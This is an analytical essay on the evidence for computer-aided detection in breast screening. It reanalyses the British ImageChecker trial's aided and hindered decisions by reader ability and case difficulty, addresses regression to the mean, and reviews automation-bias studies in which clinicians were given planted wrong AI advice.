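These intervals probably describe how readers vary on this set of cases, not how sensitivity would vary with a new set. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) found in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* that readers working alone missed 14% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57% of those it did not. With differences that large between cancers, randomly drawing 60 of them would by itself produce an interval about nine points wide, but the published one is four points wide. The comparison between the two conditions is less affected by which cancers were drawn, since both used the same ones.

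Taylor and colleagues also found no significant differences between the professions. Radiologists' sensitivity was 0.75 to 0.81 without the aid and 0.76 to 0.81 with it. Radiographers' sensitivity was 0.71 to 0.81 without the aid and 0.69 to 0.79 with it. The prompts therefore did not visibly help the radiographers, who were the less qualified group. But profession is a rough measure of ability, because the two groups' results overlap heavily. Povyakalo and colleagues later sorted the same readers by how well they discriminated between cases and reached a different conclusion.

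In the second experiment, 35 readers interpreted 120 cases, including 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed. The researchers favoured cancers that the ImageChecker marked. Sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.003 to 0.064. Specificity rose from 0.86 to 0.87, with an interval of −0.003 to 0.034. The experiment narrowly failed to show a benefit but did not rule one out, and a six-point gain in sensitivity would be consistent with the data. Because the selection of cancers favoured the software, the gain in ordinary screening would probably be smaller. An economic analysis based on both experiments found that prompting would increase costs.

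In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues counted 741 misses among the 2,994 unaided decisions on cancers in the first experiment. The software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those misses. If readers had acted on all of those marks and still found every cancer they had found without the aid, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. By the same count, it rose by about half a point. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the software made too many false marks, was poor at detecting subtle cancers, and gave prompts that could not help readers judge what they had found.

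### Decisions that change by chance

The aided and hindered decisions behind the small average effect are easy to count, but inconsistent readers produce some of both even if the aid does nothing. If a reader recalls a certain kind of cancer with probability 0.7 on each occasion, with or without the aid, 21% of the decisions on those cancers will count as aided (0.3 × 0.7) and another 21% as hindered.

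The 2005 paper counts the changes in the British trial, comparing each reader's two decisions on the same case:

| Cases | Pairs of decisions | Right only with the aid | Right only without the aid | Changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 2,988 | 220 (7.4%) | 202 (6.8%) | 14.1% |
| Cancer-free | 5,986 | 546 (9.1%) | 537 (9.0%) | 18.1% |

Chance could easily account for totals of this size. If readers departed from their usual decision on a cancer 8% of the time, about 14% of pairs would differ. The share is well below 42% partly because the decision was clear for many of the cancers. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reports that 14 of the 60 cancers were recalled by all 50 readers in both conditions.

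That later analysis also shows that readers were inconsistent on the remaining cancers. It used readers' marks on their report forms to check what had prompted each recall. In each condition, 196 recalls of women with cancer were for a harmless feature and not for the cancer, but only 78 of these involved the same reader and the same woman in both conditions. The trial's sensitivity figures count such recalls as correct.

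The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because by chance alone decisions would improve and get worse about equally often whether or not the software was right. On cancers that the software marked correctly, 147 decisions improved with the aid and 113 got worse. On cancers it did not mark correctly, 73 improved and 89 got worse. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.027). The difference is larger for women without cancer. When the software left their mammograms unmarked, 103 decisions improved and 42 got worse, but when it placed at least one false prompt, 443 improved and 495 got worse.

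This is good evidence that the prompts influenced some decisions, but the imbalances account for few of the changes on cancers, with a net gain of 34 decisions on correctly marked cancers and a net loss of 16 on the others. The remaining 372 changes cancel out within the two groups and could be due to chance or to effects of the aid that differed between readers. The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of influence, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 89 to 73 about one time in five. The tests also treat every decision as independent, although the same readers and cases appear many times, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

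A third session, in which readers interpreted the same cases without the aid again, would measure how often their decisions change even without it. But an aid can affect decisions without increasing the number of changes. Suppose that readers working alone recall each cancer with a probability of 0.7, and that the aid raises this to 0.8 for half of the reader-cancer pairs and lowers it to 0.6 for the other half. Average sensitivity remains 70%, and aided and unaided readings differ in 42% of pairs, the same percentage as two unaided readings.

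Repeating the aided reading as well would reveal the effect, because two aided readings would differ in only 40% of pairs. Write *p* for the probability of recall without the aid and *q* for the probability with it. If the readings are independent, then:

share that differ between conditions − average share that differ within a condition = average of (*q* − *p*)²

In the example, this is 42% − 41% = 1%, which is 0.1 squared. The result is zero only if the aid leaves every probability unchanged, so gains and losses cannot cancel out. But squaring shrinks moderate effects. Although the aid shifts every probability by 10 points, researchers would have to detect an excess of one point, which would take a very large study. It is often more practical to compare cases on which the aid was right with those on which it was wrong.

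### Recent reader studies

Newer reader studies report larger gains than the British trial, and some also report which errors appeared with the aid and which disappeared. In Xu and colleagues' crossover study, four senior and four junior pathologists examined breast tissue with and without an AI that gave a probability and highlighted suspicious areas. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 88.5% to 95.1% with the AI. Junior pathologists gained 10 percentage points and senior ones about 3.

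The study covered three tasks. In the first, pathologists read frozen sections, which are examined during surgery, and 11.6% of their unaided readings were wrong. With the AI, they corrected errors in 8.7% of all readings and made new errors in 2.1%. In the second task, they judged whether any cancer remained after drug treatment, correcting errors in 8.5% of readings and making new ones in 2.2%. Random changes between readings would not produce four times as many corrections as new errors, so the net benefit looks real, at least for these slides. Without repeated readings, we cannot tell how many of the new errors the AI caused.

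The third task was detecting cancer in biopsies, where the error rate fell from 11.6% to about 2.5% with the AI. Corrections amounted to 9.2% of readings, about the same as the drop in the error rate, so there were almost no new errors. But the AI classified all 100 biopsies correctly when it worked alone, so the task could not show what happens when a pathologist receives wrong advice.

Individual results can show variation that an average hides, but they are noisier. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, asked 11 radiologists to predict from brain scans taken without contrast dye whether a tumour would appear bright with the dye. Average balanced accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.3% with the AI. Eight radiologists became more accurate, one did not change and two became slightly less accurate. Each radiologist read 100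 cases, and if 20 of those decisions changed at random, the difference between the radiologist's scores with and without the AI would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, as large as the average gain. The two small declines are thus weak evidence that the AI harmed anyone. The AI alone scored 82.4%, so the radiologists would have done better on average by always following it.

The clearest recent count of correct answers lost to wrong advice comes from outside imaging. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians assessed throat disease, reviewed the output of an AI that analyses sound, and then answered again. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 38.6% to 29.9%. The AI was right in two-thirds of assessments, so accuracy rose by 7 percentage points overall.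 If the clinicians had reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong in more than about 63% of assessments, their overall accuracy would have fallen.

Clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 24 of the 102 assessments where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only somewhat more often if it was right (39%) than if it was wrong (30%), and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

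### What the US regulator requires

The FDA approved the first CAD systems through its most demanding review process, then moved mammography CAD to a less demanding one in 2020. Under the 2020 rules, a manufacturer must show that the software, used as instructed, improves readers' performance in the intended population. The FDA's guidance recommends testing this with reader studies, using analyses that allow for variation in both readers and cases.

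The rules mention accuracy measures such as sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve, but none of these shows how many decisions the aid hindered. A manufacturer that has run a crossover study already has the data to count these decisions and would only need to publish the paired results.

### Tests and clinics

Some evidence supports Strigini and colleagues' warning that readers may behave differently in trials. In a study published in 2008, David Gur and colleagues had nine radiologists reread, in a laboratory, mammograms they had read in the clinic. The radiologists did better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

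A reader who notices how common cancer is in the test set might reasonably recall women more readily and take prompts more seriously. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. In the first British experiment, where a third of the women had cancer, a woman with this shadow would have had an 83% chance of having cancer. In English screening, the figure would be about 8%. Alberdi and colleagues (2005) cite earlier evidence that radiologists do respond to the proportion of diseased cases.

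In ordinary screening, readers can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, and they often discuss difficult cases with colleagues, whereas readers in the trial decided alone. Screening readers also have much longer to learn how the software behaves. Researchers who observed readers in the trial and in everyday practice found that they soon formed expectations about what it would mark. Some used prompts to decide whether to recall a woman, although they had been told to use them only as a cue for where to look. One reader said of a woman with dense breasts that she would probably have let the case go without the prompt, but would now probably recall her. Others treated the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall.

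Longer experience with an aid could make it more useful or more harmful than a reader study suggests. Taylor and colleagues thought readers might make better use of the prompts once they were familiar with them. But readers who have learned to be reassured by a printout with no prompts could miss more of the cancers that the software fails to mark.

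## Reanalysis by reader ability and case difficulty

The British trial's 220 aided and 202 hindered decisions on cancers could be due to chance. But if the aid regularly helped some readers with some cancers and hindered others, the same software could clearly improve or worsen results in a clinic with different readers and patients.

According to Povyakalo and colleagues, the researchers who ran the trial found no evidence that the ImageChecker affected able and less able readers differently. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues sorted the cancers by difficulty in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005). They reported that cancers tended to become easier to detect with the aid if fewer than about 60% of readers missed them without it, and harder if more did. In 2013, Povyakalo's group sorted the decisions by reader ability as well, and concluded that the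 aid had helped the less able readers and hindered the most able.

### Estimating the aid's impact

The method starts with two scores, both calculated from the unaided readings. The difficulty of a cancer, *d*, is the share of readers who missed it. It averaged 0.24, but was 0 for 18 of the 60 cancers and at least 0.5 for 15 of them. A reader's discriminating ability, *s*, is her Youden's index, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57.

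Each reader read each cancer only once in each condition, which is too little to show how likely she was to recall it. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which pools information from similar readers and similar cancers. For each condition, they estimated the probability of recall, *p*, from an equation of this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + terms in *d′* and *s′*

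Here *d′* and *s′* are the two scores after a logarithmic transformation that turns 0.5 into zero, higher scores into positive numbers and lower scores into negative ones. The possible terms were *d′* and *s′*, their squares and cubes, and products such as *d′s′*. The products allow the effect of difficulty to depend on the reader.

A stepwise procedure chose the terms. It started with the constant alone and added or removed one term at a time until no change lowered the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

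AIC = deviance + 2 × number of coefficients + constant

Deviance measures how poorly the model fits the data. An extra term nearly always lowers it a little, even if the term only fits noise, so the AIC accepts a term only if it lowers the deviance by more than 2. The procedure produced a different equation for each condition:

- without the aid: a₀ + a₁*d′* + a₃*d′*³ + a₅*s′*² + a₇*d′s′*
- with the aid: b₀ + b₁*d′* + b₇*d′s′* + b₉*d′s′*²

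Subtracting the two probabilities gives the estimated impact of the aid for any combination of reader and cancer:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p* with the aid − *p* without the aid

For example, for a cancer that 28% of readers miss, the models estimate that a reader with an ability of 0.51 has a 66.3% chance of recalling it without the aid and a 75.0% chance with the aid, a gain of 8.7 points. For a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer that half the readers miss, the chance falls from 73.5% without the aid to 51.0% with it, a loss of 22.5 points. These are the largest gain and loss that the models estimate when they include all the cancers.

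To check the estimates, Povyakalo and colleagues tested the fit of both equations and rejected neither (p = 0.52 without the aid and 0.25 with it). They also modelled the probabilities of an aided decision and a hindered decision directly. The difference between the two, which should equal the impact, showed the same pattern, as did a fuller model that kept every term up to the cubes.

They then drew the impact as a contour map, with difficulty on one axis and ability on the other, and used it to choose dividing lines. They divided the readers at an ability of 0.65, with six at or above it and 44 below. They classed a cancer as difficult if at least half the readers missed it, which made 15 cancers difficult and 45 easy. Finally, they used the raw decisions to compare sensitivity with and without the aid within these groups.

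### Gains for 44 readers and losses for six

The aid was associated with a small gain in one group of decisions and a large loss in another:

| Readers | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less able | 0.898 unaided; change of +0.016 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.028) | 0.293 unaided |
| 6 ablest | 0.922 unaided | 0.404 unaided; change of −0.145 (95% interval −0.257 to −0.034) |

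The gain covers 44 × 45 = 1,980 reader-case pairs and amounts to about 32 extra recalls. The loss covers 6 × 15 = 90 pairs and amounts to about 13 fewer recalls. Together they give a net gain of about 19, close to the trial's overall net gain of 18 (220 − 202). The paper does not report the change for the other two groups, but their 930 pairs must have come out roughly even.

A different mix of readers and cancers would change the average. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on the risks and benefits of these aids, suggest estimating the effect in a new setting as a weighted sum. Each group's effect counts in proportion to how often that kind of reader meets that kind of cancer. If the two groups without a published change neither gain nor lose, and all readers see the same mix of cancers, the results would be:

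| Share of readers among the ablest | Share of cancers that are harder | Average change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (as in the trial) | 25% (as in the trial) | +0.6 points |
| 12% | 10% | +1.1 points |
| None | 25% | +1.2 points |
| 25% | 25% | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 25% | −1.2 points |
| 50% | 50% | −3.2 points |

For the cancers in the trial, the aid would break even if about a quarter of the readers were as able as the top six. This share is very uncertain. Even if the estimated gain is exactly right, the share ranges from 16% to 59% over the published interval for the loss.

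The trial found no significant benefit mainly because the gain was small to begin with. Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the null result to gains and losses that cancelled out, but their figures support this only in part. If the six most able readers had lost nothing on the harder cancers, average sensitivity would have risen by about 1.0 point instead of 0.6. With more than 400 decisions changing in one direction or the other, a rise of one point could still easily be chance.

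The paper also analyses only sensitivity, although Povyakalo and colleagues note that their method could be applied to specificity. The ablest readers' specificity with the aid would help to show whether they became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. If they recalled fewer healthy women when they used the aid, they may have become more reluctant to recall women in general without becoming worse at telling the two apart.

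### Estimates that rest on very few readers

Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the estimated impact was positive or negative, so the raw comparison is not an independent test of the map. In noisy data, a line drawn around the worst results will include some that were bad by chance, along with any that reflect real harm. The published intervals don't account for this choice of lines, so they understate the uncertainty. The line for difficulty had also moved since the 2005 analysis, from about 0.6 to 0.5.

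The most extreme estimates come from the edges of the map, where there are hardly any readers. The largest loss is for an ability of 0.758, which only one reader reached. At the other end, one reader scored 0.367 and nobody else scored below 0.45. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted separate models to interval cancers and to cancers that screening had detected, this one reader produced the most extreme estimates in both:

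| Type of cancer | Difficulty | Chance of recall without the aid | Chance of recall with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.10 | 65.7% | 92.5% |
| Screen-detected | 0.12 | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| Interval | 0.92 | 37.2% | 5.7% |
| Screen-detected | 0.70 | 32.9% | 62.1% |

The fitted curves imply that the aid raises this reader's chance of recall by 27 percentage points for one cancer and lowers it by 30 for another of almost the same difficulty. It is hard to see why the aid would do both. The curves probably overfit a few decisions by one person.

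The form of the equations also contributes to the largest estimated loss. For a cancer that half the readers missed, *d′* is zero. In the equation for aided readings, every term except the constant contains *d′*, so the model gives every reader the same 51% chance of recalling such a cancer. The equation for unaided readings has a separate ability term, a₅*s′*², which lets the ablest reader's estimate reach 73.5%, and the difference is the loss of 22.5 points. The stepwise procedure kept a separate ability term only for the unaided readings. The aid may have made ability matter less, but the ability scores also came from the unaided readings, so they would be expected to predict those readings better.

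The role of the prompts is also unclear. Among cancers that the aid marked correctly, the ablest reader's modelled chance of recall fell by as much as 43 points. We would not expect the aid's largest effect to be on these cancers if it harms readers mainly by leaving cancers unmarked. In the raw data, the six ablest readers did 12 points worse on interval cancers with the aid (95% interval 1 to 22). Their results did not change significantly on correctly marked cancers or on the others when these were analysed separately. Dividing the 90 pairs of decisions further leaves too few to tell which kind of prompt caused the harm, if any did.

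### Regression to the mean

A reader's measured ability reflects both skill and luck. She might, for instance, recall a borderline cancer one day and pass it the next. The readers with the highest scores have usually been lucky as well as skilful. When they read the same cases again, they are usually less lucky, so their scores tend to fall even if nothing else has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

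Suppose 50 equally skilled readers each recall any hard cancer 30% of the time, with or without a computer aid. Reading 15 hard cancers unaided, they average 4.5 recalls, but the six luckiest average about 7.5. If researchers label those six the ablest and have them read the same cancers again with the aid, the six will average 4.5, like everyone else, and the useless aid will appear to have cut their sensitivity from 50% to 30%.

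Regression to the mean should have a smaller effect in the British data, because the ability score covers all 180 cases and the readers did differ in skill. But the unaided readings that put the six readers in the top group are also the baseline for measuring their loss. On the harder cancers, their sensitivity fell from 0.404 to about 0.26 with the aid, slightly below the other readers' unaided 0.293. If the six had no real advantage on these cancers, regression alone would lower their sensitivity to about 0.31, the unaided average of all 50 readers. That would account for about 10 points of the 14.5-point fall.

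A rough calculation suggests that the true contribution was smaller, though still substantial:

1. Between the two conditions, 14.1% of decisions on cancers and 18.1% of decisions on cancer-free cases changed. If all these changes were chance, luck would give each ability score a standard error of about 4.4 points.
2. The scores of the 50 readers had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Luck would then account for about a third of the variance between them.
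3. The six ablest readers averaged about 0.70, which is 13 points above the mean, so about 4.5 of those points would be luck.
4. About 60% of this luck would be in sensitivity and the rest in specificity. Over 60 cancers and six readers, it comes to about 10 lucky recalls.
5. Readers disagree most about cancers of middling and high difficulty, and about half of the lucky recalls would be on the 15 harder cancers.

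On this estimate, regression to the mean explains about five of the 13 lost recalls. The other eight would be a loss of about 9 points, with an interval from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 2 if it were as wide as the published one. If the aid caused some of the changed decisions, chance caused fewer of them than this calculation assumes, and the remaining loss would be larger.

Povyakalo and colleagues considered the problem but thought it had little influence on their results, because ability and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated across the 50 readers (p = 0.08). This is a weak defence, since the correlation was about 0.25 and, with so few readers, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5.

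A more basic objection is that sensitivity is part of the ability score, so a lucky recall of a cancer raises both by the same amount, whatever the correlation between them across readers. That correlation may be low because readers who recall more women gain sensitivity but lose specificity, which leaves their ability score much the same. The six most able readers did start with higher sensitivity on the harder cancers, and those are the cancers on which their sensitivity then fell.

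Luck also affects the difficulty scores. Some cancers count as hard partly because unusually many readers happened to miss them, and readers should do better on those cancers the second time. This would make the aid look helpful on hard cancers, so luck cannot explain a loss. The objection is therefore weaker against the 2005 finding that hard cancers became harder than against the claim about the most able readers, although both come from exploratory analyses.

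### Which features the readers marked

For their 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues entered into a database the marks on readers' report forms and the suspicion rating, from 1 to 5, that readers had given each marked feature. To match the marks, they traced the prompts and the true position of each cancer onto transparent film and laid it over every report. AuntMinnieEurope, covering the work from a conference in Barcelona, reported that there were 5,839 reports and that the task took one team member six months.

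The main analysis covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. An expert radiologist identified 82 separate features of cancer on these mammograms, and the aid had correctly marked 48 of them. Alberdi and colleagues treated a rating of 3 or more as a judgement that the feature was suspicious. They then compared the same readers' reports with and without the aid:

| Feature | Change in share of readers who marked it | Change in share who judged it suspicious |
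|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancer, not correctly prompted | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |
| All cancer features | −1.0 points (not significant) | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Harmless area, falsely prompted | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |

With 50 readers, this comes to about 48 more correct judgements of suspicion on the prompted features and 63 fewer on the unprompted ones. The small average change therefore combines two opposite effects, neither of which depends on sorting readers by ability, unlike the 2013 result. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. The one-sided 95% bound is 1.2 points for the loss on unprompted features but only 0.01 points for the gain on prompted ones. Separate experiments on cancers that the software had missed also suggest harm.

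Readers marked fewer of the unprompted cancer features when they used the aid. They may have searched less thoroughly, or they may have looked at a feature, seen no prompt and decided that it was harmless. The forms do not show which.

False prompts had a clear effect on the reading of mammograms from women with cancer, the only ones in this analysis. Many of the extra marks were probably harmless, since readers could mark an area and give it a low rating. The increase in suspicion matters more, because it was larger for falsely prompted areas than for correctly prompted cancers. Alberdi and colleagues regard any effect on suspicion as unintended, since CAD's designers meant the prompts only to tell readers where to look. A radiologist at the Barcelona conference disagreed, saying of raising a reader's suspicion, "That is exactly what CAD is for." Whether this use of the prompts helps depends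 on how many of them are false.

### Recalls for the wrong feature

About 13.5% of the recalls for these 45 cancers were for a harmless feature and not for the cancer, with or without the aid:

| Decision | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for the cancer | 1,242 | 1,254 |
| Recall for a harmless feature | 196 | 196 |
| No recall | 704 | 692 |
| Total | 2,142 | 2,142 |

Sensitivity on these cancers was 58.0% without the aid and 58.5% with it when only recalls for the cancer itself counted as correct, and 67.1% and 67.7% when every recall counted. The definition changes sensitivity by 9 points but hardly changes the estimated effect of the aid.

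Counting recalls for a harmless feature as correct affects the number of decisions that changed. When a reader recalled a woman with cancer for a harmless feature in one condition, the same reader did so again in the other about 40% of the time, did not recall her about 35% of the time, and recalled her for the cancer about 25% of the time. That last group contains roughly 50 pairs of readings in each direction. A table of recall decisions counts all 100 or so pairs as correct in both conditions, although the reader found the cancer in only one.

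A recall for the wrong feature may still benefit the patient, because further tests may find the cancer. But those tests may instead concentrate on the harmless area and miss the cancer, perhaps after an unnecessary biopsy. The trial used old cases, so it could not show which would have happened. The figure of 13.5% also depends on one expert's view of where the cancers were and on one of several reasonable rules for matching the readers' marks. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a different rule could have made the figure smaller or larger.

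### Measuring ability over both conditions

In the same 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues estimated how the effect of a correct prompt varied with the reader's ability and the difficulty of the feature. They calculated ability and difficulty scores from all the readings, with and without the aid, to avoid bias from regression to the mean.

The reasoning is simple. Write *u* for a reader's luck in the unaided session and *w* for her luck in the aided one. Selecting readers for a high average favours those with a high *u* + *w*, while the apparent effect of the aid includes *w* − *u*. If luck is independent in the two sessions, then:

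covariance of (*w* − *u*) and (*w* + *u*) = variance of *w* − variance of *u*

This is zero if luck affects both sessions equally, so the readers with the best averages will not tend to decline just because researchers selected them. Some bias would remain if the aid made readers more consistent, because *w* would then vary less than *u*. Researchers could also measure ability on a separate set of cases.

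The pattern by reader ability persisted in the reanalysis. For readers with a score below 0.60, a correct prompt reduced misses, mainly on features of moderate difficulty. For a reader with a score of 0.50 and a feature missed in 40% of readings, the estimated gain was between 10 and 20 points. For the most able 10–20% of readers, correct prompts were associated with significantly more misses on features missed in about half of readings.

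This makes regression to the mean a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, but it does not establish the 2013 claim. Ten to twenty per cent of the sample is five to ten people, and they are largely the same people who performed best in the 2013 analysis. Alberdi and colleagues again found the region of harm by inspecting a fitted map, and describe the negative effects as indications that deserve further investigation. They also measured suspicion about individual features, whereas the later paper measured recalls. The benefit to less able readers has better support, because it covers more than half of the sample and is the effect a correct prompt should have.

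The 2008 result also concerns only features that the aid marked correctly, so the ablest readers' losses there cannot come from taking a missing prompt as reassurance. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that able readers may find the prompts distracting, and that after seeing many false prompts they may come to treat a prompt on a doubtful feature as a reason to be less suspicious of it. AuntMinnieEurope reported from the conference that abler readers were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks. This would fit a general tendency to discount prompts, including correct ones. But the article also reverses the finding about missing prompts, so its details may be unreliable.

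In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues also argue that less sensitive readers would rarely have found the hard cancers anyway, so any extra misses with the aid must come from the more sensitive readers. The 2013 figures don't support so firm a conclusion. Without the aid, the 44 less able readers made 193 of the 229 recalls of harder cancers, so they had many correct decisions to lose. The chapter cites an experiment by Galletta and colleagues (2005) in which errors that spelling and grammar checkers failed to flag did more damage to skilled users than to less skilled ones. This makes harm to able readers more plausible in general, but in that experiment the software gave no warning of the errors, whereas the 2008 result involved correct warnings.

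The 2005, 2008 and 2013 analyses all use the same 50 readers and the same cancers, so none replicates another. A proper test would need new readers, including many more than six able readers. Their ability would have to be measured on cases not used in the comparison, with cutoffs fixed in advance.

Such a test would have practical uses. At the Barcelona conference, an audience member suggested adjusting the aid to each reader's skill, and Alberdi and colleagues raise the possibility that some readers should not use CAD at all. But a programme would first have to know which of its readers are most able. An English reader on the minimum workload sees about 36 cancers a year. A sensitivity of 75% measured on that many cancers has a standard error of about 7 points, nearly as large as the 8-point gap in ability between the trial's average reader and its top group. Some of the cancers the reader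 misses will also be found only years later, as interval cancers or at the next screen.

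## Experiments with incorrect advice

The British trial included only about 16 cancers that the ImageChecker failed to mark, too few to show clearly how readers respond when a prompt is missing. Such cases are rare in routine screening. If 9 women in 1,000 have cancer and an aid misses a quarter of the cancers, researchers would need about 44,000 mammograms to observe 100 decisions on cancers the aid missed. They therefore assemble test sets in which the aid is wrong far more often than in routine screening.

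Researchers can look for cases that real software got wrong, or they can invent the advice and make some of it wrong. Real failures tend to occur on difficult cases, so the experiment also needs unaided readings for comparison. Invented advice can be wrong about any case, but readers may stop believing it if its mistakes are frequent or obvious.

### Cancers that the ImageChecker missed

Alberdi and colleagues used real errors by the ImageChecker in their 2004 paper. The manufacturer supplied 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The ImageChecker had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only harmless tissue on 11 and nothing on nine. Twenty readers from the British trial read the cases with the aid. The researchers made the set look like a continuation of the trial and did not tell the readers that the aid would now miss two-thirds of the cancers.

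The researchers wanted to know how often readers fail when the aid is wrong, which is one of the quantities in the sequential formula. Readers using the aid had a sensitivity of only 52%. To find out how much the difficulty of the cancers contributed to this, the researchers asked 19 other readers to interpret the same cases without the aid, and their sensitivity was 68%.

| Cancers | Recalled with the aid | Recalled without the aid | Difference | Difference beyond 9 points |
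|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correctly marked | 81% | 90% | −9 points | – |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | −13 points | −4 points |
| 9 unmarked | 21% | 46% | −25 points | −16 points |

The researchers planned the second experiment after seeing the first one's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided ones, which gives no reason to expect the aided group to be weaker. But the aided readers also did 9 points worse on the cancers that the computer marked correctly. As a rough correction, the last column subtracts those 9 points from the other rows, on the assumption that they reflect a difference between the two groups of people.

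This correction could be too small or too large. Correct prompts may have helped the aided readers a little, in which case the two groups differed by more than 9 points. Or the aid may have made readers less willing to recall anyone, in which case part of the 9 points is harm caused by the aid.

Specificity helps to test the idea that the aided readers were simply stricter. It was 90% with the aid and 86% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The paper's figures for marked and unmarked cases imply about 93% and 88%.) Suppose that readers' suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of case, and that the aided readers differ only in needing more suspicion before they recall. The table shows how many cancers they would then recall:

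| Cancers | Without the aid | Expected if specificity rises from 86% to 90% | Expected if it rises from 88% to 93% | Observed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 90% | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 58% | 53% | 53% |
| Unmarked | 46% | 38% | 33% | 21% |

Even the larger shift would lower overall sensitivity only to about 57%, so a stricter threshold alone does not explain the loss. It could explain most of the loss on cancers whose mammograms had a prompt somewhere. The remaining loss is mainly on mammograms where the aid placed no prompts.

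Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers reviewed them knowing where each one was, and the researchers used their comments to class six cancers as probably invisible. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it, so the gap remains. But this leaves only five unmarked cancers, which is a small basis for a general claim about missing prompts, and the published tests compare readers without accounting for the choice of cancers.

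### Planted mistakes

Two experiments published in 2023 used invented AI advice about BI-RADS categories. BI-RADS is a standard scale for reporting mammograms, on which 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 means probably harmless, and 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as a way to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

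| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the advice was right | Rated correctly when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice, although they are often quoted as the harm alone. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without the AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging noted. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40, but a different baseline would divide the 60-point gap differently.

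The other experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap among 92 radiologists who rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. They were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Experience made no significant difference. Six of the eight wrong suggestions were off by a single category, and not every such error would affect a patient. For example, a radiologist who rates a suspicious lesion 4 instead of 5 will normally still send the woman for a biopsy.

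Later work that included unaided readings suggests that experience protects readers from at least some false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The group was small, but the result differs from that of Dratsch and colleagues, who reported a large effect even for their most experienced radiologists.

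Pathologists show a milder version of the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first on their own and then with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but incorrect advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make their consequences worse. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

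Clinicians can also be too sceptical. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, which used software as a third reader alongside two radiologists, clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, according to DOTmed. The two groups' mammograms may have differed, so the gap does not measure distrust directly. Still, the planted-error studies do not show that radiologists in a clinic will accept most of what an AI marks.

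### When the software chooses the prompts

An observational study can make prompts look very influential. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) analysed a newer version of the ImageChecker that drew larger prompts on more suspicious areas. Eight readers, each taking a share of the mammograms, recalled 82% of the cancers with a correctly placed prompt and 15% of those without one. They recalled 94% of correctly prompted masses when the prompt was large and 71% when it was small.

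But the software had set the position and size of each prompt. A dense, irregular mass gets a large prompt, and a reader would probably recall it even without one. Many of the unmarked cancers were also found only years after these mammograms, so there may have been little to see at the time. To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to show the same mass with a large prompt to some readers and with a small prompt to others.

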